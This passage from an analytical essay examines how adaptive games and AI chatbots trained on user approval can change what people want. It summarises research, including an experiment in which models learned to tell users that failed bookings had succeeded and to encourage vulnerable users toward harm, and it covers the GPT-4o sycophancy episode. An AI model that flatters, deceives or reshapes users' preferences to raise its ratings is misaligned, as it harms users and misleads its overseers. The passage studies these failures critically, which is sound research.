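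The evidence for such a gap in gaming is weak. When the Overwatch players watched videos of loot boxes, the boxes that gave them more pleasure also left them with stronger urges to open another. Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues, in *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play*, asked 8,695 players of PowerWash Simulator, a game about cleaning dirty objects, to rate their moods as they played. Mood was about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale during play than at the start of a session. That suggests people like playing, though some of the rise may occur because players who aren't enjoying themselves stop early and give no more ratings.

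How good a session felt seems to have little to do with whether people play again soon. Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026), in *All BANG, little buck*, followed 555 American players for 30 days. Each day, the players rated how far their latest session had made them feel free, capable and connected to others. When a player's rating was one point above their own average on a seven-point scale, they were only about one percentage point more likely to play in the next 24 hours, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Among 8,969 PowerWash Simulator players, going from the bottom of the rating scale to the top predicted a session about six minutes longer, which could also have been due to chance.

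This counts against the assumption in Electronic Arts' patent that longer play is a sign of enjoyment, at least for day-to-day changes in one person's play. However, it isn't evidence that players want to play without liking it. They may play at eight o'clock every evening out of habit, or whenever they have time, and still enjoy it. A very satisfying session may also leave a player content to stop. Ballou and colleagues discuss habit and satisfaction as possible explanations, but they can't separate the two with their data.

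They also asked players what they would have done instead of their latest session. When the answer was something like sleep, exercise or work, players rated how well their basic needs were met that day just 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale. This suggests that giving up these things for a game usually does little harm in the short term, although the result relies on players' guesses about what they would have done, and the effects of lost sleep can take longer to appear.

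File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, looked directly for a gap between wanting and liking by studying how each relates to the frequency and severity of use across four kinds of drug and ten activities, including gaming. Even a clear gap among the heaviest players would not show that playing caused it, because people who feel strong urges for many things may play more.

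Regret about a purchase can be evidence that the buyer now rejects the want behind it, but a player who opens 20 loot boxes and gets nothing good may regret her luck and still approve of buying them. A publisher could reduce this problem by selling items with known contents and offering a random group of buyers a refund a week later. If buyers often returned items bought during a losing streak but rarely returned those bought at the start of a session, that would suggest the streak had produced wants they did not endorse.

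For a stronger test, researchers could randomly assign new players to an adaptive or a fixed version of a game and follow them for several months. They would ask players before each session how much they wanted to play, and during the session how much they were enjoying it. If wanting rose more relative to enjoyment in the adaptive group, the adaptive system would be the likely cause.

### Games that give players goals

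Even clear evidence that a game had created a want would not show that creating it was wrong. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), Nguyen argues that games work by shaping what players want. The book builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. For example, a marathon runner could reach the finish sooner by taxi, but taking one would not count as running the marathon.

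Nguyen distinguishes players who value winning from "striving players", who take on the goal of winning because they want the struggle of pursuing it. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people choose a means because they want the end. When the game is over, a striving player can drop the goal without feeling that she has lost anything.

Nguyen supports this with "stupid games", in which the fun comes from failing, but only if the players are trying to succeed. In Twister, people put their hands and feet on coloured spots until someone falls over. The fall is the funny part, but falling on purpose spoils it. So players have to want to stay up, even though the game would be dull if they always managed it.

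On this view, a designer chooses a player's goals as well as the rules and obstacles. A woman might care intensely about clearing red sweets during a ten-minute bus ride, then forget about them when she gets off. Her wants changed during the ride and no harm was done. This isn't a preference change as defined earlier, because it didn't last.

Nguyen's argument also helps defend adaptive difficulty. A player who values winning loses something if the game secretly gives her easier boards, because she hasn't beaten the puzzle she thinks she has. A striving player may still get the struggle she came for, and perhaps a better one. But she needs to believe that her efforts matter, and she may find it hard to keep trying if she suspects that the game will let her through after a few losses.

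But wanting to win a round is different from wanting to play another one. Nguyen's striving player keeps her ordinary values in the background while she plays. She chose the game because of those values, and she can use them to decide when to stop. Electronic Arts' difficulty system is designed to influence that decision, and the argument that games may give players temporary goals doesn't justify that influence.

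### When a score replaces a value

Nguyen also describes a harm that goals of this kind can do, called "value capture." A person with rich or subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified versions of them, often as numbers, and comes to base her decisions on those instead. Somebody may start counting her steps to get healthier, then end up walking on a sore ankle to reach 10,000. Simple points are harmless in a board game because nobody needs them to stand for anything else. The danger is greater when a score measures something people already care about in a richer way.

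The reading contest in India may have had this effect on some children, since they kept checking the ranking page after the contest ended. A child who liked stories might start choosing short ones to move up the ranking. Similarly, a person might join an online game to spend time with friends and end up playing alone to protect her rank.

Consent isn't enough to distinguish a good game from value capture. People often gladly accept a simple score because it makes it easier to know what to do and whether they are doing well. They may also not know what they are accepting. A player who starts a puzzle game agrees to care about clearing levels for a while but, as with the double-points event, she hasn't agreed to want the game more next month.

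The ability to leave matters because a goal is temporary only if the player can drop it. Deleting an app takes seconds, but a game can penalize players for leaving, as Ultima Online did when it let neglected houses decay. Matchmaking that gives an easier opponent to a player who is about to quit makes staying more attractive without penalizing her for leaving. Whether this serves her depends on whether she is later glad she stayed.

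A better dividing line is whether the game's goals affect the rest of the player's life. A wish to clear red sweets does little harm if it ends with the session. But if she pays real money for extra lives or stays up late to protect a streak, the game's goals are competing with her other values. The removal and transfer tests check for this.

Some hidden adjustments are acceptable. Mystery writers hide the murderer's identity, and readers approve because they know that the writer is hiding something and why. A player could likewise agree in advance to let a game secretly change its difficulty to keep the challenge interesting. She might be less willing to agree if the game made the same changes when it predicted she was about to stop, because the aim would then be to keep her playing.

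A publisher could test whether players endorse an adaptive game without revealing when the system adjusts play. It could offer all its adult players a choice between the adaptive game and a fixed version of similar average difficulty, and tell a random half of them plainly what the system is designed to maximise. If both groups chose the adaptive version equally often, its aim would probably not bother most players. If the informed group rejected it much more often, the publisher could no longer treat players' earlier play as approval.

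## Chatbots trained on user approval

Companies that run AI assistants also measure their users, predict how they will react and adjust the product. Some of their data comes from ratings. A thumbs-up is better evidence of what a user thinks than playing another round of a puzzle game is, because she has to decide that the answer was good. But she usually decides within seconds, before she has acted on the advice.

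A chatbot also has more ways to raise its score than a game. Electronic Arts' difficulty system could change only a player's chance of winning, while a chatbot can tell a user that she was right, that her friend treated her badly, or that it enjoys talking to her. Because the chatbot works directly on her beliefs and feelings, it is harder to tell whether she wants something new or only believes something new.

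### How ratings become a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

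People can't rate every answer, so companies commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. It does the job that a player model does in a game, though it usually describes raters in general instead of one person. If it gives two answers, A and B, the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, then in the standard version:

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

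An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The software sets the scores to fit people's past choices as closely as possible, whether they preferred an answer because it was correct or because it was flattering.

Many of these choices come from paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that companies would also like to use ratings from their own users because these are free, track satisfaction and so help the business, and let a company tailor answers to different people. User ratings also carry an extra risk, because the model has everything the user has just typed about herself, whereas it normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

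### Models trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what this kind of training could produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its answers. After each batch of conversations, they retrained the model on the ratings, using a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer.

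| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encouraged them |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Said the booking had worked, or talked them out of booking |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | Conversations in which they took the step and enjoyed it | Left out the drawbacks |
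| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed strongly, however extreme the view |

At the start of training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as this model, also became more harmful.

Realistically, not everybody in a therapy-style conversation would reward encouragement to take drugs, so in another version of the experiment only a minority did. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving the others ordinary advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not suggest gullibility, as long as something else distinguished them from other users.

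The model had adapted to a weakness that only a few users had, and nobody had designed it to do so. No such case appears in the published game trials, although a publisher's records might contain one.

Williams and his colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. In one, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The model scored better on safety benchmarks but still encouraged harm in the therapy conversations. In the other, they had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped inventing successful bookings and began a subtler deception, steering people away from booking at all. Benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded harm in the therapy conversations, the trained model's scores on them did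 not differ from the original's.

The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real people would, because the researchers chose what the simulated users rewarded. The simulated users also couldn't develop lasting preferences, since their conversations had only one or two exchanges. In the terms used for games, the therapy model exploited a fixed weakness. The advice model influenced undecided users mainly by withholding information.

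This was an early result with small models, but later evidence from released products is consistent with it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 widely used models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. When an online community had judged that somebody was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time. Neither figure shows that user ratings caused this. A 2025 update to ChatGPT provides more direct evidence.

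### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

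OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent information. It had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen:

| Answer | Main score | Users' rating | Total with 10% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
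|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

When users' ratings count for more, the flattering answer scores higher than the other, even though neither answer has changed. Training then makes flattering answers more common.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. OpenAI chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it now calls "the wrong call". Kleinberg and his co-authors' model of impulsive users predicts this sort of mistake.

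By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. It has since said that it will block a release over similar problems even when the A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, though long use can also change what satisfies them.

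The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company has not said what the model would have been like without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Still, OpenAI trained a model on user ratings, the model became more flattering, and users approved of it in a test. OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to tell whether it changed what users wanted.

### Why people go back to flattering AI

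Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how sycophancy affects them. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who got the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

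In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people also rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher after the approving version. They trusted it more and thought its answers were better. People who had received flattery described the AI as objective or fair about as often as the others did.

These people may well have changed their beliefs rather than their wants. Someone who now thinks she was right has less reason to apologise, and if she thinks the advice was fair, she has good reason to ask for more. The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the other version of the model was told to find fault. Part of the 13% could come from people who didn't want to be criticised again.

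In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with each of three unlabelled AIs and then pick one to continue with. One AI was flattering, one was challenging, and one was neutral, presenting several perspectives without taking sides. People picked the flattering AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

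Three exchanges with each AI gave these people hardly any time to develop a new taste. Most of them seem to have already wanted someone to understand them, and flattery satisfied that wish. Researchers need to follow people for longer to find out whether a flattering AI also makes the wish stronger.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

The most thorough attempt so far is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied "relationship-seeking" AI, meaning a chatbot whose replies joke, express emotion, claim personal experiences and show interest in a continuing bond. To vary this precisely, they used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed text:

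steered activity = ordinary activity + *λ* × steering vector

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-70B at five settings of *λ* from −1 to +1. At *λ* = 0, the model behaved as usual. Positive values made it warmer, and negative values made it colder and more formal. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama-3.1-70B at *λ* = 0.28.

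The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five settings. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% stayed to the end. Half discussed emotional topics and half debated government policy.

To measure liking, the researchers asked people after each conversation to rate the AI from boring to engaging and from disliked to liked, on scales of 0 to 100. To measure wanting, they asked people each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They also asked, before and after the month, how likely people were to seek companionship from AI in future.

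| Measure (0–100) | Warm settings compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer AI |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | 5.8 points higher | Compared only at the end, adjusting for earlier answers |

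The warm AI became less engaging as people grew more attached to it, the pattern one would look for given the theory of wanting and liking. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting and liking had diverged. They also point out that companies usually collect ratings from single conversations, where a warm AI has its greatest advantage.

The separation is smaller than it first appears. More than half of the narrowing in the gap came from rising ratings of the cold AI, while ratings of the warm AI fell by only about three points over the month. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so people were answering the same question about a bigger loss. This shared ending can't explain why sadness rose faster with the warm AI, but that difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Sadness at an ending also differs somewhat from the cue-triggered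 pull that Robinson and Berridge call wanting.

The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants choose at the end between finishing at once and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The rate was highest for a moderately warm AI but also high for the coldest one, so warm and cold settings did not differ significantly overall.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell while their sadness rose. That label is strong for what it measures, since any fall and any rise counted, however small. In the largest group, 45% of participants, both rose. The comparison between settings is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one, about one more fell into the dependency group. When people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI were compared with people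 who discussed politics with a cold one, the difference was one more in every 11.

The month with a warm AI had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being. As with the gaming studies, that average could hide harm to a few people, but the extra attachment brought no measurable benefit overall.

### Turning to an AI instead of a person

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the same-options test. In a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

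| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The people with non-personal topics also used ChatGPT daily for a month, and their answers barely changed, so time or familiarity with the software can't explain the rise in the other groups. The result applies to people who keep up a daily habit, though, because most of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or completed too few sessions to be counted.

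This may not be a change in preference. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people share an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, those who had talked to the AI thought it was much better at emotional support than they had expected. Somebody who discovers that a restaurant is good and goes back has the same tastes as before. The month of personal conversations could likewise have taught people that AI was better at emotional support than they had thought, without changing what they wanted.

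The five-minute experiments also support a different reading from the paper's headline finding. Among people who talked to the AI, about 68% had wanted an AI beforehand, according to the researchers' counts, and 70% said afterwards that they would choose one next time. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share fell from about 62% to 46%. The questions before and after differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people avoid confiding in strangers because they expect to be judged, and change their minds when they try it.

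To look for effects on the rest of people's lives, Ibrahim and colleagues had Americans discuss personal dilemmas with an AI 12 times over three weeks. The study had 1,364 participants, including a group without AI. Compared with people given a neutral AI, those given a flattering one came 0.37 points closer on a seven-point scale to treating it as equal to friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but spent just as much time with other people.

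Lower satisfaction with friends would be a worrying side effect because it would make the AI look better by comparison. But the group without AI did not answer the weekly questions about social life, so the difference could mean either that flattery made friends seem disappointing or that talking to a neutral AI left people in a better frame of mind when they saw their friends. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then held steady, with no sign that the desire kept growing.

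The two long trials also had conflicting results on how the relationship develops. People felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed in the British trial, and more understood in the American one. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to say why. The conflict does mean that the separation of wanting from liking found in the first trial still needs to be replicated.

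### The five tests, and the comparison with games

| Test | Result in the chatbot trials |
|---|---|
| Same options | People chose differently after a month of personal conversations, but they also knew more about the AI |
| Removal | After one session, no effect on companionship intentions a month later; no follow-up after longer use |
| Transfer | Greater interest in AI companionship generally, and slightly less satisfaction with human company |
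| Enjoyment | Liking for a warm AI fell a little while attachment rose |
| Endorsement | Not tested |

This evidence is stronger on the first and fourth tests than any available for commercial games. The researchers randomly assigned people to different AIs, asked them about their choices before and after, and measured enjoyment separately from attachment. Game companies have run larger experiments, but they mostly recorded how much people played and spent.

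The evidence on behaviour is weaker for chatbots than for games. Apart from the evidence on goodbyes, nearly all of it comes from paid volunteers reporting what they felt or would do. In the trial of easier puzzles, people were playing for their own reasons, and the company could see whether they came back. A chatbot company could run a similar test by giving some users a warmer model for a month, returning everyone to the same model, and checking whether those users still used it more for personal conversations than the others did.

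Transfer is hard to judge because moving from one chatbot to AI companionship in general is a smaller step than moving from loot boxes to a casino, and a person might take it simply because she has learned what such a product is like. As for endorsement, Kirk and colleagues asked people in advance what sort of AI they would like, and 93% said afterwards that they had enjoyed the study, but neither answer shows whether they would have agreed to become more attached to an AI.

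Unlike the game studies, the British trial tested one form of personalisation on its own, by giving half of the participants an AI that remembered their earlier conversations. These participants noticed the memory and saw the AI as slightly more of a friend, but memory made no difference to how much they liked it and had little effect on attachment. This is some evidence that a fixed personality can matter more than tailoring. But the system used memory to make replies more relevant, not to find out what would keep a particular person talking. The human trials also did not keep training the model on participants' ratings. Williams and his colleagues' simulation did, but its users had no lasting wants to change.

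## Which preferences an AI should serve when it can change them

An AI that kept learning from its users' approval, and could change their lasting wants, would have two ways to raise its score. It could give people more of what they already want, or change their wants to fit what it already provides. Anyone who sets a target for such a system has to decide whether changing people's wants in this way counts as success.

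### Satisfying preferences that move

On a common view, an AI is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as possible. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and list preference change among its known difficulties.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The goal of satisfying Alice's preferences doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one.

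The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence Alice. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than coaxing her to eat vegetables. It would support her unhealthy habits, and she would end up truly satisfied. The assistant would have done well by the common definition, although Alice would have been appalled by this outcome when she first asked for help.

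### A model with more than one self

Researchers usually describe an AI's task with a list of possible situations, a list of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single scoring function with a family of them, one for each state of mind the person could be in:

*R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

This is the score that a person in state of mind *θ* gives to action *a* when it takes the world from situation *s* to situation *s*′. The AI's actions can change *θ* as well as *s*. The researchers call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

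In their main example, only Bob's state of mind can change. At each step, an AI can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original self.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Changed Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores that Bob gives at the time. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 at first and then earns 100 each time:

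−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

With a horizon of two steps, doing nothing scores higher than influence, 20 to 0. With three steps, influence scores higher, 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step.

The same numbers can describe a puzzle game. Each day, the game can leave a player alone or push her with streak warnings and well-timed easy wins. In this example, one day of pushes makes her crave daily play. Before she has the craving, she rates a quiet day +10 and a day of pushes −100. Once she has it, she rates a quiet day −100 and a day of pushes +100. Over 30 days, leaving her alone earns 300 points, and pushing her every day earns 2,800, because only the first day scores −100. A real craving would take longer to form, but the publisher's records would still look much like this pattern of one bad rating followed by a month of excellent ones.

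A "state of mind" in this model covers anything that affects how a person scores an action, including beliefs and moods. If flattery convinces a user that she was right, she counts as changed even if she wants nothing new. The model therefore covers more than preference change as defined for games. Carroll and colleagues accept this breadth because existing methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate preferences from everything else. Economists who want to keep tastes fixed could treat *θ* as part of the situation, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each self's judgement.

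### Influence incentives and planning horizons

We can tell whether a system influenced someone only if we know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the AI with a policy of inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal way of meeting it makes the person's scoring function develop differently than it would have under inaction.

The definition applies regardless of intent. A game that gave a player a craving as a side effect of hard puzzles would meet it if every best policy had that side effect. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on what counts as inaction. In their news recommendation example, the researchers treat ordinary news as inaction but call this choice somewhat arbitrary. For the puzzle game, inaction could mean a version with fixed difficulty or no game at all, and the same system might count as influencing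 players by one standard but not the other.

A theorem in the paper shows why long planning horizons are risky. It applies when there are two possible states of mind, the AI's actions have predictable effects, and the change from one state to the other is permanent. If the changed self could get an average score per step that is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best average the original self can get forever, then maximising the sum of real-time scores creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. This is because any loss from making the change happens once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

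A system can favor influence even when the daily gain is tiny. Suppose the craving is permanent and the changed player scores her days of pushes at 11 instead of 100, one point more than she used to give an ordinary day. The first push scores 110 points less than a quiet day, and each later day gains one point. Influence then produces a higher total over any horizon of at least 112 days. A system that planned four months ahead would give her a craving she had strongly opposed, for an improvement she could hardly notice.

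Shorter horizons help limit a system's influence on its users. A system that plans one step ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps, and it has no time to recover the score it loses by influencing anyone. But a short horizon also leaves out later damage. Clickbait scores well now but leaves readers disillusioned with everything the site recommends afterwards. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will factor in the lost trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

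They conclude that no choice of planning horizon is guaranteed to remove all of a system's incentives to influence preferences. It can also be hard to tell whether a system plans only for the short term. Electronic Arts' matchmaking method plans one match ahead, but regular updates to its predictions of whether players will quit could lead it to favour slow changes in players.

### Eight objectives applied to the puzzle game

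If no choice of horizon solves the problem, we still have to choose whose scores to count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. The table shows what each one recommends over 30 days for a player who starts without the craving.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day's player scores that day | Push every day |
| Final reward | The player at the end scores the whole month | Push every day |
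| Initial reward | The player at the start scores the whole month | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shift reward | The player she would have been each day under inaction | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each day's player, but the system may not alter how her wants develop | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward | Today's player scores today, and later days don't count | Leave her alone |
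| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the player scores everything | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leave her alone |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate. The real-time objective counts the original player's −100 once, but under final reward the craving player scores the first day too, at +100, so pushing is the best choice even if the game lasts a single day. Final reward is based on the idea that people judge better in hindsight, which is often true when nobody has tampered with their judgement. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, and they see flattery as a predictable result.

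A serious defence of the real-time objective is that the craving was good for the player if she really enjoys 29 days out of 30. This defence requires her scores on different days to be on the same scale, so that one self's 100 points can outweigh another's. It also requires each self to report honestly. If the original player knew what was coming, she could score the first push below −2,600, and the best policy would be to leave her alone. The craving player could then raise her own scores in reply, and the model has no rule for deciding between them.

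Five of the objectives leave this player alone, but small changes to the story show their weaknesses. Suppose she arrives with a craving that another game gave her. Under the initial-reward objective, the best policy is now to push her every day, and to restore the craving if a holiday breaks it. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in." Asking her again each month wouldn't necessarily help, because the system would have maintained the craving that makes her say yes. The best policy under the myopic objective would also be to push her every day.

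Even an AI that serves a person's original wishes may have a reason to change them. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The best way to satisfy his original wish is to make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, which is perfect by his original preferences but scores −5 by his new ones. An AI following the natural-shift objective would do the same, because Charlie would have gone on wanting two units if the AI had done nothing.

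Constrained real-time reward rules out making Charlie anxious, but also rules out a tutor giving a child a love of reading she would not otherwise have acquired. Privileged reward could allow the tutor and rule out the anxiety if someone picks the right self to do the scoring. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought further is of this type. But the privileged reward formula can't determine which self is right, and Charlie's case shows that an AI serving a well-chosen self may still turn the person into someone else.

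Carroll and colleagues' proposal, ParetoUD, tries to avoid choosing between a person's possible selves. First, every self the person could become must find the AI's policy at least as good as inaction. Second, no other policy that meets this condition may be better for one self and worse for none. If the game could fix a bug that annoyed the player with or without the craving, ParetoUD would require the fix. But if the game could remind her to take a break, she might like the reminder in her original state and hate it if she had the craving. Because the game could give her the craving, her potential craving self can veto the reminder even if she never develops one. The more ways a system can change people, the more potential selves can block it from doing good.

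*Constructive Alignment* (2026), which tries to build on this work, argues that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice, and that caution makes alignment trivial without a way to evaluate changes in preference. ParetoUD's second condition rules out inaction whenever a better option meets the first, but such options may be rare because people's possible selves disagree about so much.

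An AI can change what people want without creating cravings or lying to them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot partner in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where each soup takes three onions and one plate. The human player gets a point of enjoyment whenever she does the job she prefers, and doing a job makes her like it more. Each onion she delivers moves her halfway towards caring only about onions, so if she starts out caring only about plates, she is 50% of the way after one onion and 87.5% after three. A player who loves onions gets three points per soup, while one who loves plates gets one. A robot that maximised real-time reward would therefore have reason to block the plates until she gave up and started on the onions. A robot that served her initial preferences would have reason to stop her from ever picking up an onion, even when that would raise the team's score, in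 case she came to enjoy it.

### Why the scores cannot settle it

Most people would judge the influence more kindly in another case with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can either leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, and energised Diana scores it at +100. Everything else in the two cases matches too, so any objective that uses only the scores must treat them alike. An objective that has the AI leave Bob alone would also have it leave Diana scrolling.

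A critic could reply that the model is too simple, and that a fuller one would include whatever makes conspiracy theories worse than exercise. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle but doubt that anyone could list and measure everything relevant for a system that deals with millions of people on every subject. Even assuming full knowledge of each self's scores, they found no neat answer, and in practice a developer would have to estimate those scores too.

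The researchers remain hopeful, because people who haven't solved this problem still help friends whose preferences are changing. They suggest that AI developers look for acceptable trade-offs rather than a perfect objective. Several accounts of what makes a trade-off acceptable use information that the scores don't include.

### Considered preferences

The craving player's +100 might be the wrong number. On this view, an AI should serve considered preferences, and a craving isn't one. Kleinberg and colleagues make the idea somewhat more precise with their model of impulsive users. A platform that knew whether a change in content appealed to impulse or to lasting interest could use behaviour to learn what people want on reflection. It could give more weight to decisions people make before they start, such as whether to open an app, than to how long they then stay.

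Learning considered preferences from behaviour, though, requires an accurate account of people's mistakes. Carroll and colleagues point out that software built on the assumption that people choose well will infer that a poor chess player is trying to lose. Kleinberg and his co-authors can separate impulse from reflection because they specify in advance how each works.

Their user also has both parts at once, and neither part changes. In the puzzle game, the two selves exist at different times. The player with the craving might think carefully about her life and conclude that she wants the pushes to continue. If a game has shaped what she wants on reflection, a more accurate measure of her reflective preferences will still include the game's influence.

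### Norms for the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as basic. They would align an AI with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected should agree on. We already judge human professionals this way. A good teacher changes what her pupils want, and we don't decide whether she was right to by adding up the scores of each child's past and future selves.

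This approach handles the cases of Bob and Diana well. Someone who hires a trainer expects nudges when she is tired as part of the job. People don't sign up to a news feed to become conspiracy theorists. The approach would also permit the reading tutor, though several of the eight objectives would not.

The role is less clear for a puzzle game. A game should entertain, and up to a point players want it to be hard to put down, so "behave as a good game would" doesn't settle whether streak warnings are acceptable. Earlier games may also have shaped the tastes of the people who negotiate the standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the changing-preference problem from one user to a population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, social networks and differences between people. If a whole society's norms can shift, an AI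 that follows them has the same problem as Alice's assistant, on a larger scale. The paper quotes Kanwal and Tran, who argued in 2026 that alignment should be about "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

### How a preference was formed

Another approach judges a new preference by its history. If Diana comes to like exercise because she tried it and felt better, the preference is hers, but not if she likes it because the trainer lied about her health, even if she would rate exercise the same in both cases. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. The approach matches how people judge influence in ordinary life, and it allows an AI to change people by informing them.

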